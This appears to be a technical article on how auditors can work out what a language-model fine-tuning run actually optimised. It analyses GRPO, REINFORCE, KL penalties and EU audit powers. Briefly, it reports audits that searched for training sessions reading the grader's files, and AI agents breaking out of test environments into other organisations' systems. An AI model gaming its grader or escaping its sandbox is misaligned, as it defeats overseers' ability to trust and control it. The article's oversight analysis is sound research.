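# Can an Auditor Recover the Effective Objective of a Training Run from Its Code and Logs?

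## What "effective objective" means and what an auditor has to work with

Developers fine-tune a language model by adjusting its parameters after it has learned from a large body of text, usually to make it better at following instructions or solving problems. They state the purpose of a run in a report or model card and write a loss function to match. The direction in which the parameters move also depends on smaller details, such as how the code averages over words or which answers it discards. An auditor has to use the code, logs and saved models to work out what the run optimised, and these may not always be enough.

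Two training scripts with different labels can make the same updates. Suppose the first, labelled supervised fine-tuning, has the model write four answers to a maths question, discards the wrong ones, and raises the log-probability of the right ones, dividing the total by four. The second, labelled reinforcement learning, gives a right answer a reward of 1 and a wrong answer a reward of 0, multiplies each answer's gradient by its reward, and averages over the four. Multiplying by 0 has the same effect as discarding the answer, so with the same random seed the two scripts' updates match, up to rounding. Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning on outputs the model generated. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) starts from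 GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt, removes several of its terms, and arrives at a gradient of the same form as the supervised one.

Two training scripts can look nearly alike but average their losses differently. Suppose both compute a loss for every token (a word or piece of a word). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example with two answers, one of five tokens whose losses add up to 14 and one of ten tokens whose losses add up to 19. If the code averages within each answer and then across answers, the batch loss is (2.8 + 1.9)/2 = 2.35, and a token in the short answer has twice the weight of a token in the long one. If the code averages over all fifteen tokens, the loss is 2.2 and every token has equal weight. The difference may be a single line that a reviewer could easily miss, but the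 two runs diverge from the first step.

### One training step

Language generation fits the standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning well, except that it has no built-in reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) define the state as the text so far, an action as the next token, and the new state as the old text with that token added. The policy, π, is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs given an input. Unlike a game of Go, which ends in a win or a loss, a paragraph has no score until somebody builds a way of scoring it.

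A training step begins when the program draws a prompt from its dataset, such as "What is 17 × 23?". The model produces several answers by sampling one token at a time from its own probabilities. A grader (a program or model that scores outputs) gives each answer a reward, perhaps 1 for 391 and 0 for anything else. The code combines the rewards and log-probabilities into a single number, the loss, and computes its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change for a small change in each parameter. An optimiser then adjusts all the parameters in a direction that should lower the loss. The program periodically saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, and the last checkpoint becomes the finished model.

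Supervised fine-tuning leaves out the sampling and the grading. Developers supply the answers, and the run maximises the sum of log π(yᵢ | xᵢ) over pairs of prompt xᵢ and answer yᵢ. Each pair contributes the gradient ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ), the direction in which the answer becomes more likely. Davis and Recht write the reinforcement learning update with the same ingredient:

θ ← θ + η · (1/M) · Σᵢ Zᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

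θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size and M for the number of sampled answers. Zᵢ is the advantage weight, the number by which the code multiplies a sampled answer's log-probability gradient. The weight makes the answer more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The simplest choice sets Zᵢ equal to the reward. This is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Williams published in 1992, and it maximises the expected reward. For a prompt x, the expected reward is Σ π(y|x) r(y), summed over all possible answers y, so its gradient is Σ r(y) ∇π(y|x). Because ∇ log π = ∇π / π, this gradient equals Σ π(y|x) r(y) ∇ log π(y|x), the average of r(y) ∇ log π(y|x) over answers drawn from the model. The program can estimate this average, called the policy gradient, from a handful of samples. It never has to differentiate the reward, so the grader can be a unit test, a person clicking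 a button or another language model.

Many runs also charge the model for moving away from where it began. They aim to maximise

E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where the reference policy π_ref is the model from which the run started, or another that the developers want it to stay near. KL(π‖π_ref), the reverse KL, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from π. An answer that the current model gives with probability 0.5 and the reference model with probability 0.25 has a log-ratio of about 0.69, so at β = 0.1 it costs roughly 0.07 of reward. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting into odd text that the grader happens to score highly.

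### Four objectives in one run

The stated objective of a training run is what its developers say it was meant to optimise. If they announce a run to make a model better at maths, the stated objective is correct answers to maths problems. Annex XI of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of general-purpose models to document this objective ("what the model is designed to optimise for"), along with their training methods and key design choices.

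The code for this run gives +1 to a correct final answer and −1 to a wrong one. Its loss function averages over the tokens of each answer and then over answers. The coded objective is the loss and reward as a reader would understand them from their names and formulas. For this run, most readers would write it as E[r], the expected correctness score.

However, the averaging divides each answer's weight by its length |y|. Replacing r with r/|y| in the REINFORCE calculation shows that the expected update is exactly the gradient of E[r/|y|]. A correct answer then scores 0.01 if it is 100 tokens long and 0.0025 if it is 400, while a wrong answer scores −0.01 at 100 tokens and −0.0025 at 400. Training therefore favors short answers when the model is right and long answers when it is going to be wrong. A run's effective objective is a function that its expected parameter updates in fact increase,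 if one exists, and here that function is E[r/|y|].

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Under per-answer averaging, incorrect responses tended to be longer than correct ones. This is consistent with the arithmetic but doesn't prove that the averaging was the cause, since hard questions probably get answers that are both long and wrong, and another method in the comparison produced the same bias. GRPO also centres and rescales its rewards, so the identity with E[r/|y|] is exact only for the plain version above.

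The learned goal is what the trained model itself pursues, if it can be said to have a goal. It may differ from the effective objective. A model that learned to solve problems correctly and one that learned to produce whatever the answer-checker accepts would earn the same rewards as long as the checker made no mistakes on the training prompts.

The definition of the effective objective deliberately requires only that updates increase it, so one update rule can have many effective objectives. For example, with one question in the dataset, an update that raises the probability p of a correct answer also raises log p and p³. The natural objective to report is the function whose gradient equals the expected update, but for some rules no such function exists. Every rule does have an update field, which is the expected parameter change at each setting of the parameters.

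### When evidence fixes an objective

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines precisely how far evidence can determine an objective. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is optimised for it, but the definitions apply to any kind of evidence. Let f map each candidate objective to the evidence it would produce, with the rest of the run held fixed. Two candidates R₁ and R₂ belong to the same class when f(R₁) = f(R₂). An objective is identifiable from the evidence when its class has only one member, and partially identifiable when the evidence narrows it only to a known set of alternatives.

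If a log records only which of two answers scored higher, the reward functions r, 2r and r + 5 all produce the same log and fall into one class. An auditor can tell them apart if the log includes the raw scores.

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. Skalse and Abate call this ambiguity tolerance: a question tolerates the ambiguity of some evidence if its answer is the same for all objectives that the evidence cannot distinguish. The ranking log is enough to establish which answer the run favoured, but not how strongly. Skalse and Abate also prove that anything computed from a piece of evidence is at least as ambiguous as the evidence itself. If the full reward log cannot distinguish two objectives, a dashboard of average rewards cannot either. Likewise, no analysis of the finished model can recover a distinction that is missing from the complete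 series of checkpoints.

Some ambiguity comes from sampling. Davis and Recht note that fine-tuning on correct answers makes no progress if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer. By the same reasoning, two reward functions that disagree only about answers the model never sampled produce identical logs and updates. The framework also assumes unlimited data and a correct f. An auditor who misunderstands how objectives produce evidence, for instance by overlooking the division by length, may confidently choose the wrong class.

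### Senses in which two objectives are the same

Disputes about what a run "really" optimised often turn on which kind of sameness people have in mind.

- Equal values: the two functions return the same number at every setting of the parameters, as when a programmer rearranges a formula.
- Equal gradients: the functions may differ by a constant. Adding 5 to every reward leaves the gradient of E[r] unchanged, because the probabilities still sum to one. It does change the individual sampled updates, which become noisier, so two finite runs can still part ways.
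- Equal optima: the same policies come out best. Davis and Recht show that several popular methods maximise different increasing functions of p, the probability of a correct answer. For a sufficiently expressive model all of these have the same optimum, with all the probability on correct answers. Their gradients differ. On a question the model gets right a tenth of the time, log p pulls ten times as hard as p does, and on one it gets right half the time only twice as hard.
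- Equal behaviour on the training prompts: the trained models answer alike wherever the run tested them, and perhaps nowhere else.
- Equal behaviour everywhere: the trained models are the same policy on every possible input.

Equal values imply equal gradients, and equal gradients at every setting of the parameters imply equal optima, but neither converse holds. The two behavioural senses are defined by comparing trained models, so they depend on the starting point and the stopping time as well as on the objective. Even equal behaviour everywhere does not determine a unique reward, because potential shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Somebody checking whether a developer described a run honestly will care about gradients, while somebody deciding whether to deploy the model will care more about behaviour on inputs that the training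 never covered.

### The evidence and who can see it

| Evidence | What it holds | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Code and configuration | Update rule, reward formula, settings | Proof that this version is the one that ran |
| Data | Prompts and, in supervised runs, target answers | The order and mixture the run used |
| Grader prompts | Instructions to a model that scores answers | The exact grader model behind them |
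| Reward logs | Scores, losses, sizes of updates | Individual scores, if only averages survive |
| Checkpoints | Parameters at intervals | The optimiser's internal state |
| Final model | Behaviour on any input one cares to try | The history of the run |

A checkpoint is much more useful to an auditor if training can be restarted from it. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) study a client who pays an untrusted provider to fine-tune a model. They argue that the auditor needs not only the weights but also the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random number generator, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data. With these, the auditor can rerun chosen steps and compare the results with the provider's records. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The method's weakness is that a small sample of steps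 can miss false ones. If an auditor checks 10 random steps out of 200, the chance of catching a single false step is 5%, and the chance of catching at least one of ten is about 41%.

Replay across different machines is harder, because floating-point addition gives slightly different results depending on the order of the terms. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed that order throughout a pretraining run and released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so that anyone can recompute a step on ordinary hardware. They call such a model fully auditable, a tier above open-source models, which come with the training recipe, and open-weight models, which come with only the weights. Either kind of replay establishes that the declared computation took place but does not show what it maximises, so the run that averages over length would pass.

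Internal teams have access to the most evidence. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers audited their own reinforcement learning every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time across 147 training environments. They searched for sessions that had read the grader's files and for suspicious clusters of identical scores, and confirmed each finding in the raw event logs before acting on it. Outside reviewers have only what a contract or public release provides, which for a closed model may be no more than the ability to send it prompts.

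Regulators are the newest auditors. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office normally starts by demanding information, which can include how a provider trained its models. If the answers are insufficient, or if it is investigating systemic risks, it may evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

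The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, goes further. Access may extend to model weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The relevant article does not mention reward logs, grader prompts or intermediate checkpoints. The wording on employees' access looks broad enough to cover them, but the regulation refers to access to the model, and a provider could argue that the records of a training run are not part of it.

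A more serious limit is when the Commission can inspect training. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads this as covering post-training that precedes any deployment. On that reading, the Commission could not inspect a fine-tuning run while it was under way, although the provider would have to provide documentation of the training once the model was on the market.

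The exemption is now in dispute. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office found insufficient (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January, and people familiar with the matter say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even though they happened during internal research (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The EU's technology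 chief, Henna Virkkunen, has named security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models as topics of the requests, but not what a training run optimised.

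## How the weights on sampled answers determine what is maximised

The earlier script samples four answers to a maths question, discards the wrong ones and divides the summed gradient by four. Its expected update is the gradient of p, the probability that the model answers correctly. If a programmer changes the divisor from four to the number of correct answers, the objective moves from p towards log p, which gives more weight to hard questions. Davis and Recht show how to work out the new objective from the update line, provided that the grader marks every answer either right or wrong.

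### From the update line to a function of p

Davis and Recht consider objectives of the form E[h(p)], the average over prompts of some increasing function h of p. They let the advantage weight Zᵢ depend on whether answer i is right and on s, the number of right answers among the other M − 1 answers to the same prompt. The code multiplies the answer's gradient by b_s if the answer is right and by a_s if it is wrong.

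1. Hold s fixed. Zᵢ is then an ordinary reward that pays b_s for a right answer and a_s for a wrong one. By the policy-gradient identity, the expected value of Zᵢ ∇ log π is the gradient of b_s·p + a_s·(1 − p), which is (b_s − a_s)∇p.
2. Average over s. The other answers are independent draws, so s follows a binomial distribution, and the expected update is h′(p)∇p, where h′(p) = Σ (b_s − a_s) · C(M−1, s) · pˢ(1 − p)^(M−1−s), summed over s from 0 to M − 1.
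3. Integrate. By the chain rule, h′(p)∇p is the gradient of h(p).

The formula depends only on the difference b_s − a_s, so a script that assigns +1 and −1 has the same expected update as one that assigns 2 and 0.

For REINFORCE, b_s is 1 and a_s is 0. The binomial probabilities add up to 1, so h′(p) = 1 and h(p) = p.

The version of rejection sampling with the changed divisor averages the gradients of the correct answers and skips the prompt if there are none, so b_s = M/(s + 1) and a_s = 0. The sum is then h′(p) = (1 − (1 − p)^M)/p, which approaches 1/p, the derivative of log p, as M grows.

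GRPO uses the weight

Zᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

where the mean and standard deviation run over the M answers to the prompt and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With many answers and ε = 0, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Subtracting the mean leaves the expected update alone, and the division turns it into ∇p/√(p(1 − p)). This is the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p). No arcsine appears anywhere in GRPO's code, and somebody reading the names would probably write down E[r] for all three methods.

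Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, give a shortcut for finding the objective when groups are large. If the code multiplies the average gradient of the right answers by ω₊(p) and subtracts the average gradient of the wrong ones multiplied by ω₋(p), then h′(p) = ω₊(p)/p + ω₋(p)/(1 − p). They apply this to a common change to GRPO, which multiplies the update by the share of wrong answers so that hard questions count for more. The resulting objective is arcsin(√p) + √(p(1 − p)).

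### Which questions the run improves

The derivative h′(p) is the value that the objective places on a small gain in p.

| Method | h(p) | h′ at p = 0.1 | h′ at p = 0.5 | h′ at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, large M | log p | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |
| GRPO, large M | 2·arcsin(√p) | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 |

Under REINFORCE, a one-percentage-point gain in success rate counts equally on every question. Under log p, it counts nine times as much on a question the model gets right 10% of the time as on one it gets right 90% of the time. Under GRPO, it counts equally on those two questions and less on one with a success rate in between.

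Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe GRPO as giving extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, while Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, object that it gives them too little. The two papers appear to disagree because they measure different things. The gradient of p, the probability of a right answer, is p(1 − p) times a contrast, which is the average log-probability gradient of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. Li and colleagues look at the factor multiplying this contrast. For GRPO, that factor is p(1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.3 at p = 0.1, 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.3 at p = 0.9. For Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division by the standard deviation, it is p(1 − p), or 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09 at the same values of p. GRPO therefore gives very easy and very hard questions less relative weight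 than a rule that weights every contrast equally, but more than plain expected reward does.

Li and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the factor √(p(1 − p)) removed. Compared with the same model under GRPO, it soon had more questions that it always got right and fewer that it always got wrong. They take this as confirmation that the factor does harm. In Davis and Recht's terms, removing the factor changes the objective. The modified rule divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation, so the objective becomes log(p/(1 − p)), for which h′ is 11.1 at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9.

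The weighting matters more when more questions have very low or very high success rates. Bay and Yearick used Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on 215,608 problems from the Big-Math dataset to calculate the share of the total gradient that would go to problems with success rates below 10% or above 90%. In the large-group limit, that share is 24.7% for GRPO and 13.9% without the division. With eight answers per prompt, the gap is much smaller, at 17.0% against 14.3%.

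Bay and Yearick then simulated training on 6,000 questions, each with its own single parameter. After 150 steps, the mean success rate on the quarter of questions that were hardest at the start was 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Part of this gap may be due to faster training, since at equal learning rates GRPO's steps are at least twice as large on every question. The simulation also leaves out the interactions between questions that a real model would have.

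### Settings that change the objective

For REINFORCE, sampling more answers per prompt only makes the estimate less noisy, but for the other two methods it changes h itself. The table gives h′ at p = 0.1.

| Answers per prompt | REINFORCE | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 5.7 | 2.33 |
| 16 | 1 | 8.15 | 2.85 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 10 | 3.33 |

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the rejection-sampling column. The logarithm expands as log p = −Σ (1 − p)ᵏ/k, where (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail, and a run with M answers per prompt maximises the sum of the first M terms. Maximising the first term alone is the same as maximising expected reward. The objective also depends on how the code handles prompts with no correct answer. The paper's recommended code subtracts a baseline but skips these prompts, which removes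 the last term, so eight answers give the objective that seven otherwise would. Davis and Recht note that a run can target log p exactly if it keeps sampling each prompt until it has a set number of correct answers.

For GRPO, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) proves that h′ lies between 2(M − 1)/M and √(M − 1). With two answers, both bounds equal 1, so GRPO maximises p and matches REINFORCE in expectation. With eight, h′ stays between 1.75 and 2.65 and never reaches the 3.33 of the idealised formula. The main reason is that a group whose answers are all right or all wrong has no spread and so contributes nothing. Bay and Yearick calculate that this would happen to 44% of groups on Big-Math with eight answers per prompt. It takes 11 answers to come within 5% of the idealised weight for a question with p = 0.5, and 69 for one with p = 0.05.

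The constant ε moves h back towards p. In a large group, h′ becomes 1/(√(p(1 − p)) + ε), so setting ε = 1 would make h′ nearly constant, at 0.77, 0.67 and 0.77 for the three success rates. A value like 10⁻⁵ has almost no effect when rewards are right-or-wrong, because the smallest non-zero standard deviation in a group of eight is 0.33.

The rule for choosing prompts also affects the objective. In *Prompts Live on an Arc*, Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) prove that if a prompt with success rate p is included in an update with probability w(p), the derivative of the objective changes from h′(p) to w(p)h′(p). Many runs concentrate on questions of middling difficulty to save computation. If such a run used GRPO with w(p) proportional to p(1 − p), the weights at p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would be in the ratio 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. Middling questions would then get the most weight, whereas GRPO alone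 gives them the least.

DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups whose answers all received the same reward and replaces them with groups from other prompts. This only rescales the objective, since the discarded groups had no gradient. If the code instead redraws answers to the same prompt until their rewards differ, the objective changes. With eight answers, h′ rises from 2.33 to 4.09 at p = 0.1 but barely changes from 1.86 at p = 0.5. A log entry such as "resampled degenerate groups" could describe either procedure.

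GRPO's standard formula also divides each answer's loss by its length in tokens. Suppose that right answers to a question have a tokens and wrong ones b tokens. The rule from Thrampoulidis and colleagues then gives

h′(p) = ((1 − p)/a + p/b) / √(p(1 − p))

With a = 100 and b = 400, the weights at the three success rates, multiplied by 100, are 3.08, 1.25 and 1.08. They no longer have GRPO's symmetry and look more like the weights for log p. If the right answers are the long ones, the pattern reverses. Questions that need long answers get less weight than those that need short ones. When right answers to the same question vary in length, p alone no longer determines the update.

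### When the choice of h matters

If the dataset had a single question, maximising any increasing h would be the same problem. The choice of h also doesn't change the optimum for a model that can answer every question correctly. Davis and Recht compare the dispute over GRPO and REINFORCE to the one over log loss and hinge loss in classification, where the two losses usually produce comparable classifiers given enough data. They see no reason to prefer any h to p itself, but say the practical effects are hard to guess when there are many questions.

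The objectives favour different outcomes when a model cannot do as well as possible on every question at once. Suppose a small model, trained on two questions, could end up in one of three states.

| Success rates on the two questions | Sum of p | Sum of log p | Sum of 2·arcsin(√p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.40 | 1.38 | −0.94 | **4.23** |
| 0.90 and 0.53 | **1.43** | −0.74 | 4.13 |
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 1.40 | **−0.71** | 3.96 |

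A different state scores highest under each objective, and the one that scores highest under GRPO's has the lowest average accuracy. Stopping training early has a similar effect, because accuracy will have improved mostly on the questions with large weights.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) instead describes GRPO's division as an adaptive step size, with which the run still increases p but takes longer steps on questions where the reward varies little. The two descriptions are equivalent for one question in isolation, but not for several questions that share parameters, because changing the step size on only some questions changes the direction of the total step. For example, a step that raises p from 0.10 to 0.11 on one question and lowers it from 0.50 to 0.485 on another reduces average accuracy but raises GRPO's objective by about 3.33 × 0.01 − 2 × 0.015 = 0.003. GRPO would take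 this step, while REINFORCE would take the opposite one. An auditor who reports that the run "maximised accuracy with an adaptive step size" would get this case wrong.

### Adding the KL penalty and repeated rounds

The calculations so far leave out the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, includes it. In this analysis training proceeds in rounds. Each round computes GRPO's weights from the previous policy and then finds the policy that is best under those weights, with a penalty of β KL(π‖π_ref). Write the odds of a correct answer as p/(1 − p). After each round,

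odds = reference odds × exp(1/(βσ))

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the previous policy. Starting from p = 0.1 with β = 1, successive rounds give 0.76, 0.53 and 0.45, and the success rate stays at about 0.45. Without GRPO's division the exponent would be 1/β and the run would settle at 0.23. Dividing by σ therefore weakens the penalty, and does so most when the model's answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

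Mroueh proves that every resting point lies above the reference model's success rate, as long as that rate is neither 0 nor 1. Mroueh tested this by training a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school maths problems with β = 0.1. Average success on held-out questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, but it hardly changed on questions that the reference model never got right. Both results agree with the theory in direction but not in size. At β = 0.1, the formula predicts near-certain success on any question that the reference model gets right even one time in fifty. Mroueh attributes the gap to computational and statistical error. The formula also assumes unlimited optimisation, and one pass through the data falls well short of that.

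Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, look for policies that further training would leave unchanged. They use the penalty from GRPO's original formula, which is labelled KL(π‖π_ref) but acts like KL(π_ref‖π) near the current policy. With β = 1 and a starting success rate of 0.1, their equations give such a policy a success rate of 0.59 for large groups and 0.32 for groups of two. So "GRPO with β = 1" can describe training runs that lead to quite different success rates. At smaller values of β, the differences nearly vanish. With β = 0.04, which they give as the default in a popular training library, the success rate is at least 0.96 for groups of two and 0.998 for large groups, for any question that the reference model has some chance of getting right.

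The effect of the penalty also depends on where the code applies it. Some programs subtract it from the reward before normalising, and others add it to the loss afterwards. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that normalisation rescales the penalty along with the reward, by h′(p), only in the first case. Two configuration files with the same β can therefore specify different trade-offs between reward and penalty.

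### Rare correct answers

Evidence suggests that GRPO is not good at bringing out solutions that the model seldom finds, even though h′ is large for hard questions under GRPO. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a theorem-proving model with GRPO on about 9,600 statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. They ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by their probability under the original model. Training usually raised the probability of the most likely proofs but almost never raised that of the least likely ones.

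On held-out theorems, the trained model did better than the original when each model had up to about 16 attempts per theorem, but worse when each had several hundred. If a model proves a theorem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which rises with p. The trained model's success rate per attempt must therefore have fallen on some theorems, presumably ones that the original model proved only occasionally.

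He et al. argue that nothing in GRPO's loss favours probable proofs, and suspect that the optimiser causes the bias. A simpler mechanism may account for part of the effect. The objective h(p) depends only on p, the total probability of all correct answers, but a gradient step also depends on how that total is divided among them. Suppose a model gives one correct proof with probability 0.89, another with probability 0.01 and a wrong one with probability 0.10, and that each has its own adjustable score, which a softmax turns into a probability. A small step up the gradient of p raises the score of the common proof 89 times as much as that of the rare one. Once the probabilities have been rescaled to sum to one, the common proof has become more likely and the rare proof less likely. The direction of the step is the same for every increasing h, so switching from GRPO to REINFORCE would not prevent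 this.

He and colleagues tried two remedies. One lowers the reward of a correct proof by up to a quarter if it is among the more probable in its group, so the reward no longer depends only on correctness. The other makes several passes over each batch of answers. The original model solved 7,707 of the training theorems with 32 attempts each. This rose to 7,860 during standard GRPO training, 8,008 with two passes per batch, and 8,065 with two passes and the modified reward. The improved runs also had a KL penalty five times as strong, but He and colleagues report that this change alone did not substantially improve results with many attempts.

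### Several updates per batch

The derivation of h assumes that the program samples fresh answers for every update. Many programs instead reuse a batch without recomputing the advantages. They multiply each weight by the ratio of new to old probability to correct for the answers having come from a slightly older policy. If the old success rate was p₀, then in a large group, and without clipping, the later updates follow the gradient of the linear function h′(p₀)·p. This line is tangent to h at p₀ and diverges from it as p moves away. For a question that starts at p₀ = 0.1, GRPO would still use a weight of 3.33 when p reached 0.5, where the weight computed from fresh answers would be 2.

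In practice, a clipping rule usually interrupts optimisation by zeroing the gradient of any answer whose probability has moved too far in the direction of its weight. He and colleagues think extra passes helped rare proofs because the first steps push the common proofs up to the clipping limit, leaving only the rare ones to improve. If so, the number of passes per batch affects which answers a run reinforces, and an auditor would need to know it along with the reward and the group size.

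### Scores other than right and wrong

With partial credit, p no longer summarises the model's performance on a question, so the three-step derivation fails. REINFORCE still maximises the expected score, but GRPO is harder to describe. Adding 5 to every score in a group or doubling them all leaves GRPO's weights unchanged, apart from the effect of ε, so an auditor cannot recover the scale of the reward from the updates. Vojnovic and Yun observe that in groups of two, the weights are always +1 for the better answer and −1 for the worse. A pair scoring 0.9 and 0.1 therefore gets the same weights as a pair scoring 0.51 and 0.50. When three or more scores are possible, there is no guarantee that the expected update is the gradient of any function.

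Normalisation can also inflate a minor part of the reward. Suppose the code gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer plus 0.01 for tidy formatting, and that all eight answers to a hard question are wrong but one is tidy. The scores differ only by the bonus, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation gives the tidy answer a weight of about 2.65. A lone correct answer in a group of eight would get the same weight if formatting did not vary. So when every answer to a question is wrong, the run can train on tidiness as strongly as it would on correctness, even though the reward formula values correctness a hundred times as much. The size of ε does matter here, since 10⁻⁵ changes the weight very little but 0.01 would cut it to about 0.66.

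An auditor can sometimes calculate where such a run will end up even without a general formula. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards that include a bonus for diversity within the group, so each answer's score depends on the others. For groups of four, the predicted balance between two answers was 0.875 without the division by the standard deviation and 0.686 with it. The second figure has no closed form and was calculated numerically. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division ended at 0.695.

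## KL penalties and clipping whose effect differs from their name

GRPO's original KL penalty has a different effect from the one its name suggests, because the code estimates the KL from sampled answers, adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it automatically. The estimate can be right on average while its derivative is wrong, so an auditor who checks only the estimate may report a penalty that the run never applied. Clipping is meant to keep updates small, but it may also push a model in a particular direction, even when the rewards are random.

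### Why the derivative of a correct estimate can be wrong

Training libraries compute gradients by automatic differentiation, which traces each arithmetic step from the loss back to the parameters. It treats the sampled answers as fixed data. This is harmless in supervised fine-tuning, where the answers come from a dataset. A KL estimate, however, averages over answers drawn from the model, so a change in the parameters alters both the estimate for each answer and how often the model gives that answer. If K(y) is the estimate for answer y, the product rule gives

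∇E[K] = E[∇K] + E[K ∇ log π]

and automatic differentiation returns only E[∇K].

Most code uses one of three estimators, which the researcher John Schulman set out in a blog post. With u = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a sampled answer y, they are:

- K1 = −log u, which is the log-ratio from the definition of the KL, so its average is exactly KL(π‖π_ref).
- K2 = ½(log u)², the squared estimator, whose average is close to the KL only when the two policies are close.
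- K3 = u − 1 − log u, which has the same average as K1, because u − 1 averages to zero over answers drawn from π. It is never negative and usually varies less.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out what each estimator does when a program adds it to the loss and differentiates. For a single draw, the derivative of K1 is ∇ log π(y), which averages to zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The penalty then adds noise and nothing else. The derivative of K2 is log(π/π_ref) ∇ log π, whose average is exactly the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref), even though K2 itself is a biased estimate. The derivative of K3 is (1 − u) ∇ log π. The 1 contributes nothing on average, and averaging −u ∇ log π over answers from π is the same as averaging −∇ log π over answers from π_ref. The result is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the forward KL. (Tang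 and Munos call this one the reverse KL.)

A program can instead put the KL estimate in the reward by computing K(y), treating it as a constant and subtracting β times it from the answer's score. The policy gradient then includes E[K ∇ log π] but omits E[∇K]. The omission has no effect for K1, because E[∇K1] is zero. For K3, the omitted term is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), so the penalty is effectively on KL(π‖π_ref) minus KL(π_ref‖π).

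Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, the reference model answers each with probability 0.5, and the only parameter is the log-odds of A. In the table, a positive gradient means the penalty pulls the probability of A back towards 0.5.

| Term in the code | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Exact KL(π‖π_ref) | 0.368 | 0.198 |
| K1 in the loss | 0.368 | 0 |
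| K2 in the loss | 0.285 | 0.198 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.368 | 0.400 |
| K1 in the reward | 0.368 | 0.198 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.368 | −0.202 |

Putting K3 in the reward pushes the model further from the reference. K3 is 2.39 for answer B and 0.14 for answer A, so the penalty falls mainly on B, which is already rare, and makes it rarer.

*f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) proves a rule that often lets an auditor read the effective penalty off the loss. The rule applies when the answers come from the current model and the loss is a strictly convex function of Δ = log π(y) − log π_ref(y) with its minimum at zero. Differentiating such a loss gives the gradient of a particular f-divergence, one of a family of measures of difference between distributions that includes KL in both directions. K2, which is ½Δ², gives the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref), and K3, which is e^(−Δ) − 1 + Δ, gives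 the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π). The rule does not cover K1, which is Δ itself, because a straight line has no minimum.

### The policies that the penalties lead to

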